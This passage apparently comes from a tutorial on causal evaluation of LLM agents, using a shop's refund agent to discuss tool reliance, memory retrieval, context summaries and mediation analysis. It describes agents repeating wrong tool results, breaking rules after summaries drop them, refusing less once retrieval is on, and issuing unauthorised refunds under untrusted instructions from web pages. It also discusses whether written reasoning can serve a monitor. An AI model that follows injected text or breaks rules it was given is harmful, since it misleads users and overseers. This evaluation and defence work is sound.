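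Rewriting a tool's description can't supply information that its results lack. *AT-AT* (2026), a system that improves tools automatically, could rewrite either the descriptions alone or the tools' code as well. In its airline tasks, refund eligibility depended on comparing two timestamps, and the agent behaved differently once a tool returned the result of that comparison. The shop could similarly have its account lookup return "47 days since purchase" instead of a date.

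Replacing a correct result with a wrong one shows how much the agent depends on the tool, but not whether a bad tool is worse than none. To test this, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, added a condition in which the agent could make the same calls but got no evidence back. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure overlap with the correct answers to questions that require facts from several pages.

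| Model | Correct pages | No evidence | Wrong pages throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

If a share q of runs gets wrong pages throughout and the others get correct ones, Qwen's average score is 44.8 − 40.1q. This falls below 22.3, its score without the tool, when q exceeds 56%. For GPT-4o the limit is only 21%, because it loses more from wrong pages. A stronger model can therefore need a more reliable tool for the tool to be worth having. Wrong pages lowered Qwen's score much less when correct ones followed, to 39.1.

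Newer models also accept wrong results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) altered web search results to give a plausible wrong answer. Fourteen models repeated that answer 68% of the time on average. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated it about half the time. On questions these four had answered correctly without search, they still repeated the wrong answer 33% to 40% of the time.

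For some tools, the effect of a wrong result also depends on how it reaches the model. Six models repeated a wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from a program they had run, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied it. With altered search results, the route made little difference (75.4% through the tool, 77.4% from the user). An evaluator who tests a calculation tool by pasting a false result into the prompt may therefore greatly overestimate the agent's safety.

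The same study tested remedies with both correct and wrong search results. Telling the models to compare search results with their own knowledge cut the share of wrong answers they repeated from 75.4% to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicting results with further calls cut that share only to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy. Testing only with wrong results would have made the first instruction look better, because it would have missed the drop in accuracy.

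### Rescue and harm

An intervention can save some runs that would have failed and ruin others that would have succeeded. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases rescues and harms. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the effect Y(1) − Y(0) is +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 if the outcome stays the same. The average effect is therefore the share of rescues minus the share of harms.

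Separate runs without and with the intervention give the success rates p₀ and p₁, but not these shares. If h is the share of harms, the share of rescues is p₁ − p₀ + h, and h can be anything from max(0, p₀ − p₁) to min(p₀, 1 − p₁). In the shop, where web retrieval raises the success rate from 60% to 66%, it might rescue 6% of requests and harm none, or rescue 40% and harm 34%. In the second case, a rule for when to use the web could raise the success rate by far more than the tool's average effect.

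Xiao and colleagues counted rescues and harms by forking runs of an agent based on Qwen3 14B on tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A quarter of the way through each run, they replaced what the agent saw with an observation from one or two actions earlier, removed it, or left it correct. The simulated house didn't change. One copy of the run then did a "refresh", an extra look around whose result was added to the context, either immediately or after one, two or four more actions. The other copy continued without it. The results for 106 tasks were as follows.

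| Observation | Rescues | Harms | Average effect of refresh (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points (−9.4 to 0.9) |
| Two actions out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points (−2.8 to 16.0) |

Refreshing an outdated observation changed the outcome of 27 tasks, but the net gain was only 7 tasks. Both intervals include zero, and in a further 100 tasks the effects were 0 and +4 points. There is reasonable but not strong evidence that a refresh helps more when the observation is outdated.

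The evidence on timing is weaker still. In the 93 tasks that the agent had originally completed, a refresh had a better effect when observations were outdated than when they were correct. The gap was 14 points for an immediate refresh, and 18, 15 and 14 points for a refresh after one, two and four actions. These differences between delays are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

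In a placebo test on 67 tasks, a full refresh four actions after an outdated observation raised success by 13.4 points. A version that looked around but hid the result from the agent raised it by 10.5 points, and also rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued. Asking the agent to reconsider its plan raised success by 1.5 points. Surprisingly, most of the benefit didn't require the new information, and the experiment doesn't explain where that benefit came from.

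Xiao and colleagues had the model always choose its most likely next token, so that each copy had one fixed continuation. With random sampling, some pairs will look like rescues or harms even if the intervention does nothing. If each copy independently succeeds 70% of the time, 21% of pairs will look like rescues (0.3 × 0.7) and 21% like harms. Most agents sample randomly, so the shop should run several continuations of each copy and look for situations where the intervention clearly raises or lowers the chance of success.

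Xiao and colleagues used the paired runs to train a rule that decides when to refresh. It predicts whether the agent has received a faulty observation and how likely the task is to succeed with and without a refresh, and it weights a predicted harm twice as heavily as a predicted rescue. They tested it on 75 new tasks, running each with observations that were correct, missing, or one or two actions out of date. Over the 300 runs, success rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, with 11 rescues and 2 harms. The rule never refreshed when the observation was correct. A simpler rule, which refreshed whenever an observation looked faulty, refreshed about as often and raised success by 2 points, with 6 rescues and no harms. The difference between the two rules could easily be due to chance.

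Three quarters of the test runs contained a deliberate fault, which makes the 3-point gain larger than it would be in ordinary use. The gain averaged 4 points in the faulty runs, so if one run in ten had such a fault, the rule would add about 0.4 points overall.

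## Intervening on retrieval and memory

Switching the shop's policy search on and off shows the search's overall contribution. The shop may also want to know which policy passages, or which notes its agent saved from earlier conversations, are worth keeping. Deleting one and rerunning the requests often reveals nothing, because a stored text can affect an answer only if the retriever passes it to the model.

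### The chance of retrieval times the effect once retrieved

Suppose one note records that kettles from a faulty batch qualify for an immediate refund. For a certain request, the retriever returns the note in 10% of runs, and seeing it raises the model's chance of resolving the request by 30 percentage points. Storing the note then raises the success rate by 0.1 × 30 = 3 percentage points. If the retriever never returned the note, storing it would have no effect, even though seeing it would still raise the model's chance of success by 30 points.

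Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, prove the general rule. For a memory m and a request q,

U(m | q) = P(m ∈ R | q) × U_R(m | q)

where R is the set of memories the retriever returns, U is the effect of having m in the store, and U_R is the effect of having it in R. The size of R stays fixed, so U_R compares m with the memory that would otherwise take its place. The rule assumes that the store influences the answer only through the retrieved text. It would fail if, for example, the shop's prompt also listed the titles of all stored notes.

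To estimate the average effect of having a note in memory, the chance of retrieving it must be multiplied by the effect of seeing it for each request, before averaging over requests. Suppose the retriever returns a note about a kettle for every request about that kettle, and for no others. These are 10% of all requests, and seeing the note adds 30 points on them and nothing elsewhere. Having the note in memory therefore adds 3 points on average. Multiplying the average chance of retrieval (10%) by the average effect of seeing the note (3 points) would give 0.3 points, which is ten times too small.

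A retriever that ranks notes by similarity usually returns the same notes for the same request. Any note below the cut-off has no chance of reaching the model, so positivity fails. Runs with and without that note in the store have identical contexts, so their outcomes differ only by chance. The failure is easy to miss because the estimated effect is close to zero, as it would be for a useless note.

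Deleting many memories at random hardly helps. If the retriever returns six memories and each memory has a 10% chance of deletion, the memory ranked 23rd would be retrieved less than once in 100 million runs. When Behnam and Wang tried random deletion, 52.2% of the changes to the store did not affect which memories were retrieved.

They also measured how often the problem occurs. On LongMemEval, a test of assistants' memory of long chat histories, the retriever never returned 61 of the 113 memories needed to answer the questions (54%). On LoCoMo, which uses conversations spread over many sessions, the share was 67% of 359. Mem0, a memory system already in use, missed 28% of 109. Retrieving more memories would not have fixed this, because Mem0 would have had to return 138 of the 291 in its store to include half of those it had missed.

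### Filling some places at random

Behnam and Wang's solution is to randomise what the model sees instead of what the store contains:

1. Choose a pool of memories to test, for example 32.
2. Let the retriever fill most of the places in the context, say four of six, and reserve the rest.
3. In each run, fill the reserved places with memories drawn from the pool with known probabilities.
4. Balance the draws so that every memory appears almost equally often. In 90 runs with two reserved places, there are 180 places for 32 memories, so each appears five or six times. With independent draws, about a third of them would appear fewer than five times.
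5. For each memory, compare the runs in which it appeared with those in which it did not.

The estimator in the last step weights each run by the inverse of its probability, as Arena does for its randomised configurations. If a memory appears in n of T runs, runs with it get a weight of T/n and runs without it get T/(T − n). Balanced assignment makes these weights the same for every run in a group, so they cancel, leaving a simple difference:

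estimated effect = average outcome of the n runs with m − average outcome of the T − n runs without m

Suppose the agent resolves 5 of the 6 runs with the kettle note and 42 of the 84 without it. The estimated effect is 83% − 50% = +33 points, with a standard error of about 16 points, nearly all of it due to the small number of runs with the note. The number of runs needed grows with the size of the pool, not the store. With two reserved places per run, showing each of 320 memories five times would take 800 runs (5 × 320 / 2). In live use, those places might otherwise have held something more helpful to the customer.

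Behnam and Wang used Gemini 3.7 Flash on LongMemEval to test whether the estimated effects were higher for memories that the questions required than for other memories. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen required memory has a higher estimated effect than a randomly chosen other one (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.54 for random deletion and 0.66 for random places. For memories that the retriever returned at least 80% of the time, the two methods differed by only 0.003, so the gain came from restoring positivity and not from a better formula.

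An AUC of 0.66 is still modest, and the test was favourable because Behnam and Wang built the pool to contain the required memories. Pools chosen by three practical rules included almost none of them, so the shop could use this design only for notes it already suspects are useful.

Effects are also harder to measure when a question needs several missing memories. The share of correct answers stayed near 0.2 until the model had every required memory, then jumped to 0.73. When two places are filled at random from a pool of 32 memories, any given pair appears together in an average of one run out of 496. If a request needs two missing memories, the estimated effect of each will probably be near zero.

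### Why a known effect does not settle what to keep

Deleting a memory also makes it impossible to measure its effect again, so Behnam and Wang derive a cautious rule that deletes a memory only if its estimated effect is far enough below zero. The margin grows with the ratio of future requests the memory could affect to requests before the next review. If this ratio is 10, the estimate has to be at least 0.9 standard errors below zero, and if it is 100, at least 1.7. On LongMemEval, the margin cut the number of required memories that were deleted from 27 to 6.

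The rule requires one number per memory, but a memory's effect depends on the request, and the shop has to decide what to keep before it knows the next request. On LoCoMo, 77 of 109 required memories mattered for only one question in thirty. If the kettle note adds 30 points to one request in thirty, its average effect is 1 point, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. Using each memory's largest effect has the opposite problem, because almost every memory seems to help with something.

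The AUC was 0.78 for the question on which Behnam and Wang had estimated the effects, but fell to 0.58 when they pooled the estimates across questions. No way of combining the estimates had a correlation above 0.10 with what a memory contributed to new questions. They present their method as a way to measure effects and do not claim that it can be used to decide what to delete.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) shows that rarely used memories can together improve an agent's performance. DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate rose by 2.9 percentage points with a condensed list of 12 rules drawn from its past work, and by 9.5 points with the full set of 191. The study attributes the difference to 144 rules that each came from a single case. GLM-5 gained nothing from its own full set of 72. Because each model wrote its own rules, the comparison doesn't show whether GLM-5 had worse rules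 or made less use of them.

### Testing one memory at a time

An evaluator can isolate the effect of a memory's content by bypassing the retriever. In *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer 87 questions based on LoCoMo with no memory, with one memory, and with an altered copy of that memory. The altered copy tests whether a benefit depends on the exact wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, useful memories raised the score by an average of 0.307, while irrelevant ones lowered it by an average of 0.009 and deliberately misleading ones by an average of 0.033.

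The last figure understates the harm misleading memories can do, because the model succeeded on only 3.4% of the questions without any memory, leaving few correct answers to spoil. In the shop, a false note would do the most damage to requests that the agent would otherwise get right, so an evaluator should add it to the passages the agent normally receives. Testing each memory on its own also misses interactions between them. For example, two notes with the same content will each look valuable, although the shop needs only one.

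Srivastava's scoring needs the correct answer, so it works only on test questions. Using the measured effects to choose memories gave a final score of 0.846, compared with 0.839 for an ordinary similarity search. The method also selected none of the misleading memories, while the similarity search selected 61% of them. That difference is weak evidence because the method used labels that marked some memories as harmful.

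Even a clear effect does not show which part of the stored information produced it. *ReplayLens* (2026) built five pairs of memory systems. The two systems in each pair made the same decisions as each other with the original records and with an empty memory, so an evaluator who only switched the memory on and off would have judged them equivalent. After a controlled rearrangement of the records, however, their decisions differed.

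### Summaries against fuller history

During long runs, many agents replace the older part of their context with a summary to save space. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured the effect by forking AppWorld runs at 590 points where a summary was due. From the same rebuilt state, one version continued with the new summary and the latest step, while the other continued with the fuller context of any previous summary and every step since. The 4,640 continuations each ran for up to five actions. MiniMax-M3 was both the agent and the summariser.

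Summaries led to more actions that failed with an error, with 0.108 more per run at the first action alone. From the second action on, the agent also repeated more of its earlier calls. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an example in which the agent had already stored some payment requests in program variables. With the fuller context, no run wasted any of its first three actions. With the summary, four of five runs hit an error because the program could not find variables that the summary described, and then fetched the same requests again.

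Pakhomov and Nijkamp reanalysed all 590 points. Summaries added an average of 0.35 failed or repeated actions over the first three actions, with an increase at 344 of the points. But the estimate for any one point is noisy because it rests on only three to five runs of each version. When they split those runs in half, estimates from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.40. Their best method for predicting harmful summaries from earlier history reached an AUC of 0.66, so an agent could not reliably tell when to delay one. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) also ran GPT-5.6 Luna and found that most summaries did mild harm while a few did severe harm, which an average over all summaries would hide.

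Wasted actions don't always change the final result, because AppWorld lets an agent look up lost information again. Min and colleagues therefore also compared complete runs on 168 tasks, with each task run twice. They tested a widely used summary prompt and one they had improved by comparing summaries that led to more wasted actions with those that led to fewer.

| Tasks completed | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi K2.7 Code |
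|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Widely used summary prompt | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Improved summary prompt | 77.1% | 84.5% |

Summarising lowered Kimi's score by 36.6 points with one prompt and raised it by 1.8 with the other, although the gain is small enough to be chance. An evaluator who reports the effect of summarising therefore needs to name the prompt. The context limit also matters. Min and colleagues set it at 4,096 tokens, far below what current models can read, so each run needed more summaries than it would in ordinary use.

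They also tested how much recent steps still influence the agent once they are summarised. At the same decision point, they sampled 24 possible next actions with the recent steps in full, summarised or left out, and compared each set with the actions chosen with the complete history. The total variation distance was 0.149 with the steps in full, 0.233 with the summary and 0.289 with the steps left out. By this measure, the summary made up only about 40% of the difference between leaving the steps out and including them in full.

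Other tasks give mixed results. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), removing the original records left agents unable to answer some questions from the organised summaries alone. *S3Gym* (2026) compared summaries with raw history for seven models in several games. Summaries did better on average in Nullify and Tetris, and raw history did better in Minesweeper and Snake. Summaries seem to work best when past experience can be reduced to a stable rule, and worst when success depends on details of the current state.

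### Rules that disappear from the summary

Summarizing an agent's history can make the agent less safe even when it can still do its work. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, no model broke the rule. After a single summary, the models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it.

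Violations occurred almost only when the summary had dropped the rule, but this correlation could have another explanation, such as harder tasks causing both the violations and the worse summaries. Chen therefore edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen restored it to the same summary. The model also followed the rule in a long context without a summary, so context length was not the cause.

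Chen then had three models act on one another's summaries, with 15 runs for each combination. The table gives the share of runs that broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looks safe when it reads its own summaries, but not when it reads the other two models' summaries. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure and the acting model does not. The claim about the summariser is well supported, but the claim about the acting model is too strong, because with DeepSeek's summaries the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted.

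Summaries raised violations of rules specific to one organisation by 50 points, and violations of general safety norms, which models tend to follow anyway, by 6. The effect also depended on where the rule was in the context. In a smaller test with three models, summarising did not change violations of rules in the system message, which the software left intact, but raised violations by 33 points when the rule had arrived as a tool's output. The shop's agent receives its refund policy this way, through the policy search. A team that tests only short conversations would miss the problem. Chen's remedy, copying the rule back in after every summary, reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens.

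The full history isn't a perfectly safe baseline either. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports that compliance with "do not" rules fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, across 12 models. An evaluator should compare a summary with both a full history of realistic length and a short context that contains the rule.

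### Having retrieval, and what it returns

Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals when nobody has tampered with the documents. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five small models, including GPT-4o mini, the same harmful requests without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. In some runs, they also told the model to consider safety before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The table shows the five models' average refusal rates on two benchmarks, with the same agent software for both kinds of retrieval.

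| | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Web with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 97% | 80% | 78% | 86% |
| Second benchmark | 84% | 63% | 61% | 70% |

On these requests, nearly all of the decline came with the first step, from no retrieval to Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline as access widens. Safety instructions recovered about 40% of the loss, although the researchers say the instructions failed. Retrieval did make answers more accurate. On questions about Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.2's average score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5.

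This comparison gives the total effect of turning a chatbot into an agent that searches. The agent software added its own instructions, and each model decided whether to search, what to search for and what to read. Yu and colleagues infer that the mere presence of retrieved text changes a model's behaviour, but their design can't separate the effect of the text from the effects of the other changes.

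In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) saved real web pages on the topics of harmful requests and gave the same pages in different ways to eight open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| How the page reached the model | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Fetched with a tool in an earlier, harmless turn | 2.44 |
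| Fetched with a tool as part of the harmful request | 2.66 |

Using a tool made no difference to the score on average when the model fetched the page before it saw the harmful request. Fetching the page and answering in the same turn raised the score by about 0.2. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model that has started a task by fetching a page is more likely to finish it. The wording of the requests also differed slightly between the three versions, which may explain some of the gap.

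Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised compliance by 25% on average compared with no page. The models fetched these pages with the tool, so the figure includes the tool's effect as well as the text's. According to Nawal and colleagues, the harmful details in the responses came from the model's own knowledge, not from the page. A filter that removes dangerous pages would therefore miss much of the problem.

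The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether the content of the retrieved page matters. Yu and colleagues found that the loss of safety depended little on how deep or accurate the search was, whereas Nawal and colleagues found the strongest effects when the page was relevant to the request. Both could be right, since shallow and deep searches may both return pages on the topic. Using an unrelated page of the same length as a placebo would help settle this.

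The shop can run the same test on the manufacturer's warranty page that seems to cause unauthorised refunds. It could save the page and rerun the requests four ways: without the page, with the page pasted into the prompt, with the agent fetching the page, and with the agent fetching an unrelated page. If the pasted page causes as many unauthorised refunds as the fetched one, the shop should change the text, perhaps by labelling it as the manufacturer's terms and not the shop's. If the unrelated page also causes them, relabelling won't help, and the shop should look at how the agent behaves after any web call.

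## Separating direct from indirect effects: mediation analysis

Web retrieval raises the shop's rate of unauthorised refunds from 2.9% to 8.2%. The cause may be untrusted instructions, which are instructions in the model's context that come from outside the shop, such as a statement on a manufacturer's page that retailers must refund faulty goods on request. The more of the increase these instructions cause, the more it would help to filter them out. Mediation analysis, which statisticians developed mainly for medicine and social science, divides a total effect into the part that passes through a chosen mediator and the part that bypasses it.

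### Controlled and natural effects

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) illustrates the distinction with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. If every patient takes the same amount of aspirin, the difference in outcome between those on the drug and those off it is a controlled direct effect, which may depend on the aspirin dose. If each patient instead takes as much aspirin as they would without the drug, the difference is the natural direct effect, which shows whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. The natural indirect effect is the change in outcome when patients stay on the drug but switch from the amount of aspirin they would take without it to the amount they would take with it.

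For the shop, let R be 1 with web retrieval on and 0 with it off, let M be 1 if untrusted instructions reach the context, and let Y be 1 if the agent pays an unauthorised refund. M(r) is the value of M with retrieval set to r, and Y(r, m) is the outcome with retrieval set to r and M set to m. Then:

controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

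natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The term Y(1, M(0)) describes a run with retrieval on in which untrusted instructions appear only if they would have appeared with retrieval off. Adding the two natural effects cancels this term and leaves the total effect. The natural direct effect goes back to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992), and some statisticians still call it the "pure" direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect because, as Pearl points out, a researcher can block the indirect path by fixing the mediator but can't block the direct path by fixing any variable.

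### The refund calculation

Suppose the shop runs tests in which it sets both R and M, and finds the following rates of unauthorised refunds. The last column shows how often untrusted instructions appear when the shop does not set M.

| | Refunds without instructions | Refunds with instructions | How often instructions appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web off | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Web on | 1% | 25% | 30% |

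With the web off, instructions can still arrive in documents that customers paste into the chat. The controlled direct effect of retrieval is to lower the refund rate by 1 point when there are no instructions, perhaps because the agent can check the real warranty terms, and to raise it by 5 points when there are.

To get the natural effects, the shop weights these rates by how often instructions appear.

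| Web retrieval | Instructions appear as often as with the | Unauthorised refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Off | web off | 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9% |
| On | web off | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.2% |
| On | web on | 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 25% = 8.2% |

The total effect is 8.2 − 2.9 = +5.3 points. The natural direct effect is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 points, and the natural indirect effect is 8.2 − 2.2 = +6.0 points. The instructions that retrieval brings in cause the whole increase in unauthorised refunds, while retrieval's other effects make them slightly rarer.

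The shop should therefore filter the text and keep retrieval. Removing the web tool would cut unauthorised refunds to 2.9% but lower the share of resolved requests from 66% to 60%. A filter that caught every instruction retrieval adds would cut unauthorised refunds to 2.2%, and the agent would keep the useful pages. If the filter misses a share f of these instructions, and the ones it misses are no more harmful than the others, the rate is 2.2% + 6.0% × f. This is below the 2.9% from removing the tool as long as the filter catches more than about 88% of the instructions.

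The earlier test in which every web call returned "no relevant pages found" could not have shown this. It gave a rate of 3.0% because it removed the useful text along with the instructions. A filter that deletes whole pages would have the same drawback.

### When the two paths oppose each other

Researchers often summarise a mediation analysis by the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. For the shop this is 6.0/5.3 = 1.13, so 113% of the effect would pass through the instructions. This makes no sense as a share, and it happens because the direct effect has the opposite sign to the indirect effect. The ratio grows as the two effects come closer to cancelling, and would be 60 if the direct effect were −5.9 points.

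The proportion mediated also depends on how the evaluator splits the total effect. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) measures the indirect effect with the treatment off and the direct effect with the mediator at its treated level. With the web off but instructions as frequent as with it on, the refund rate would be 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4%. The indirect effect is then 7.4 − 2.9 = +4.5 points, the direct effect is 8.2 − 7.4 = +0.8 points, and the proportion mediated is 85%, which looks normal. The two splits differ because instructions add 24 points to the refund rate with the web on and only 18 with it off. Both are valid, but a shop that plans to keep retrieval and filter the text needs the earlier split, which gives a direct effect of −0.7 points.

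Mahale ran into this problem when planning an experiment on whether an agent's logs show which steps mattered most to its decisions. Before any data existed, Mahale pre-registered a plan to rank steps by their mediated share, to test whether logs are most misleading about steps that act mainly through later ones. Mahale then constructed a case where a step has a total effect of +0.30 and a direct effect of −0.10, so its indirect effect is +0.40 and its share is 4/3. A step that acts only through later steps has a share of 1, so the planned ranking would have put it below the constructed step, whose direct and indirect effects oppose each other.

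Statisticians had known about this problem for thirty years, as Mahale acknowledges. Mahale recorded an amendment to the plan that leaves the share undefined if the direct and total effects have opposite signs, if the direct effect is larger than the total effect, or if the total effect is close to zero. The evaluator must report how many steps this excludes. Capping the share at 1 would only have hidden the problem. Mahale has not yet run the experiment, so can't say how often opposing effects occur in working agents.

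Opposing effects are probably common in agents that check their own work. A retrieved passage may make the model more likely to propose a refund and also make the approval rule more likely to block it. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Kaituo Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the loss from the prompt formatting that tools require, the loss from the tool-calling protocol and the gain from executing the tool. When problems contained distracting text, the gain was often smaller than the combined losses. An evaluator should report such effects separately, in points, and leave out the proportion mediated.

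### Four assumptions

The refund calculation used tests that set both R and M. Without such tests, an evaluator needs the four assumptions below, as stated in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016). C stands for recorded background variables, such as the type of request, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Assumption | Meaning for the shop |
|---|---|
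| Y(r, m) ⊥ R given C | Nothing unrecorded influences both the use of retrieval and the refund |
| M(r) ⊥ R given C | Nothing unrecorded influences both the use of retrieval and the instructions |
| Y(r, m) ⊥ M given R and C | Nothing unrecorded influences both the instructions and the refund |
| Y(r, m) ⊥ M(r′) given C | Whether instructions would appear with one retrieval setting gives no information about the refund with the other |

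Switching retrieval on and off at random guarantees only the first two. Robins and Greenland showed that comparing runs with the same value of the mediator can still give the wrong direct effect. For example, suppose 450 of 1,000 requests concern goods with a manufacturer's guarantee, and untrusted instructions appear only in these. When no untrusted instructions appear, the agent wrongly refunds 4.75% of the guarantee requests and none of the others, whether or not it has web access.

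| Requests without instructions | Web off | Web on |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee requests | 400 | 150 |
| Other requests | 550 | 550 |
| Wrong refunds | 19 of 950 (2.0%) | 7 of 700 (1.0%) |

Retrieval seems to prevent 1 wrong refund in 100, but it has no direct effect in this example. The difference appears only because retrieval brings instructions into risky requests, which removes those requests from the comparison. The refund calculation gave the same 1-point difference, so an evaluator who took its rates from logs could not tell a real benefit from this error. Randomizing both R and M prevents the error and is enough to measure a controlled direct effect.

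The last assumption relates quantities from two conditions that can't both hold in one run, such as the outcome with the web on and the instructions that would have appeared with it off. Statisticians call it a cross-world assumption. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) gives an example where it fails. The treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by the same amount, yet the indirect effect is −0.2.

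For example, suppose that in 20% of the shop's requests, retrieval brings in an instruction that stops an unauthorised refund, such as "send the customer to the manufacturer". In another 40%, an instruction would cause an unauthorised refund, but retrieval never brings in an instruction. Retrieval then makes instructions 20 points more common, and instructions raise unauthorised refunds by 40 − 20 = 20 points on average. But every instruction that retrieval brings in prevents an unauthorised refund, so the indirect effect is −20 points.

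Medical researchers usually have to accept the cross-world assumption without testing it. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, a study of resuscitation by bystanders, lists all four conditions and acknowledges that heart rhythm violates the last one, because the compressions may have changed the rhythm before anyone records it. Agents have the same problem when retrieval changes an earlier step that influences both the mediator and the outcome. One way to avoid it is to estimate interventional effects, which are defined by drawing the mediator at random from its distribution.

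### Moving a mediator from one run to another

Pearl notes that measuring a natural direct effect would mean testing the same patients twice, with and without the treatment. Imai describes a crossover design of this kind, in which the researcher observes the mediator under one treatment, then switches the treatment and holds the mediator at the observed value. A patient may still feel the first treatment during the second, but the shop can reset its agent and do the following for each request:

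1. Run the request with the web off, and save any untrusted instructions that reach the context.
2. Run it with the web on, and save the instructions again.
3. Run it with the web on, but replace the instructions from retrieved pages with whatever the first run recorded, which will usually be nothing.
4. Run it with the web on and put the second run's own instructions back in by the same method.

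The natural direct effect is the average outcome of the third run minus that of the first, and the natural indirect effect is the average outcome of the second run minus that of the third. If the fourth run's results differ from the second's, inserting text itself affects the agent, and the other comparisons are unreliable.

The shop doesn't need the cross-world assumption here, because the third run produces Y(1, M(0)) directly. The request and starting state are the same in every run, so only the random draws differ, and these can be independent across runs. Moving the actual text is also better than setting M to "yes" or "no", because some instructions are far more persuasive than others. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, require that a mediator not have several versions with different effects.

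Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, show that an experiment can also measure the natural direct effect if the researcher can switch parts of the treatment on and off separately. A text filter, for example, blocks the instructions and leaves the rest of retrieval on.

### Written reasoning as a mediator

Researchers have used mediation analysis inside language models since *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020), which treated individual neurons as mediators of gender bias. The method is now a standard tool called "activation patching". In agents, the mediator that researchers have manipulated most directly is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This matters for safety because, as *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) explains, reading the reasoning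 helps a monitor only if the information that determines the answer passes through that reasoning rather than going directly from the prompt to the answer.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this with two small models that had to archive log files without touching locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model write its reasoning for each history, and then swapped the reasoning between the two. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B moved the file in 114 pairs.

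| | Reasoning written for "locked" | Reasoning written for "unlocked" |
|---|---|---|
| History in which the file is locked | 0 | 43 |
| History in which the file is unlocked | At most 2 | 45 |

Unlocking the file raises the chance of a move by 39 percentage points in total (45 of 114). Changing only the reasoning, with the history still "locked", raises it by 38 points, so nearly all of the effect passes through the reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B gave a similar result, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the swap. Because the agent's actions depend on its reasoning, altered reasoning can also lead it to break a rule.

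With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 18. That is a controlled direct effect of 12 points with the reasoning fixed at "empty". The history had almost no effect of its own once the model had reasoning to follow, so this result does not mean that 12 of the 39 points normally bypass the reasoning. Removing a mediator can create a direct path that the agent hardly uses in normal operation.

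It is less clear which part of the reasoning matters, but the model seems to follow the plan its reasoning arrives at more than the facts stated along the way. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences stating whether the file was locked, the model's decision to move it changed in only one pair. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete locked files in 49% of its attempts without reasoning, 32% with an accurate table of every file's state, and 6% with its own reasoning.

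Reasoning is a strong mediator in some systems but not others. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a robot received an instruction naming the wrong object, and inserting the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the lost success rate. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), another robot succeeded 89% of the time with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. The uncertainty is about 10 points either way, small enough to rule out an effect as large as the first robot's.

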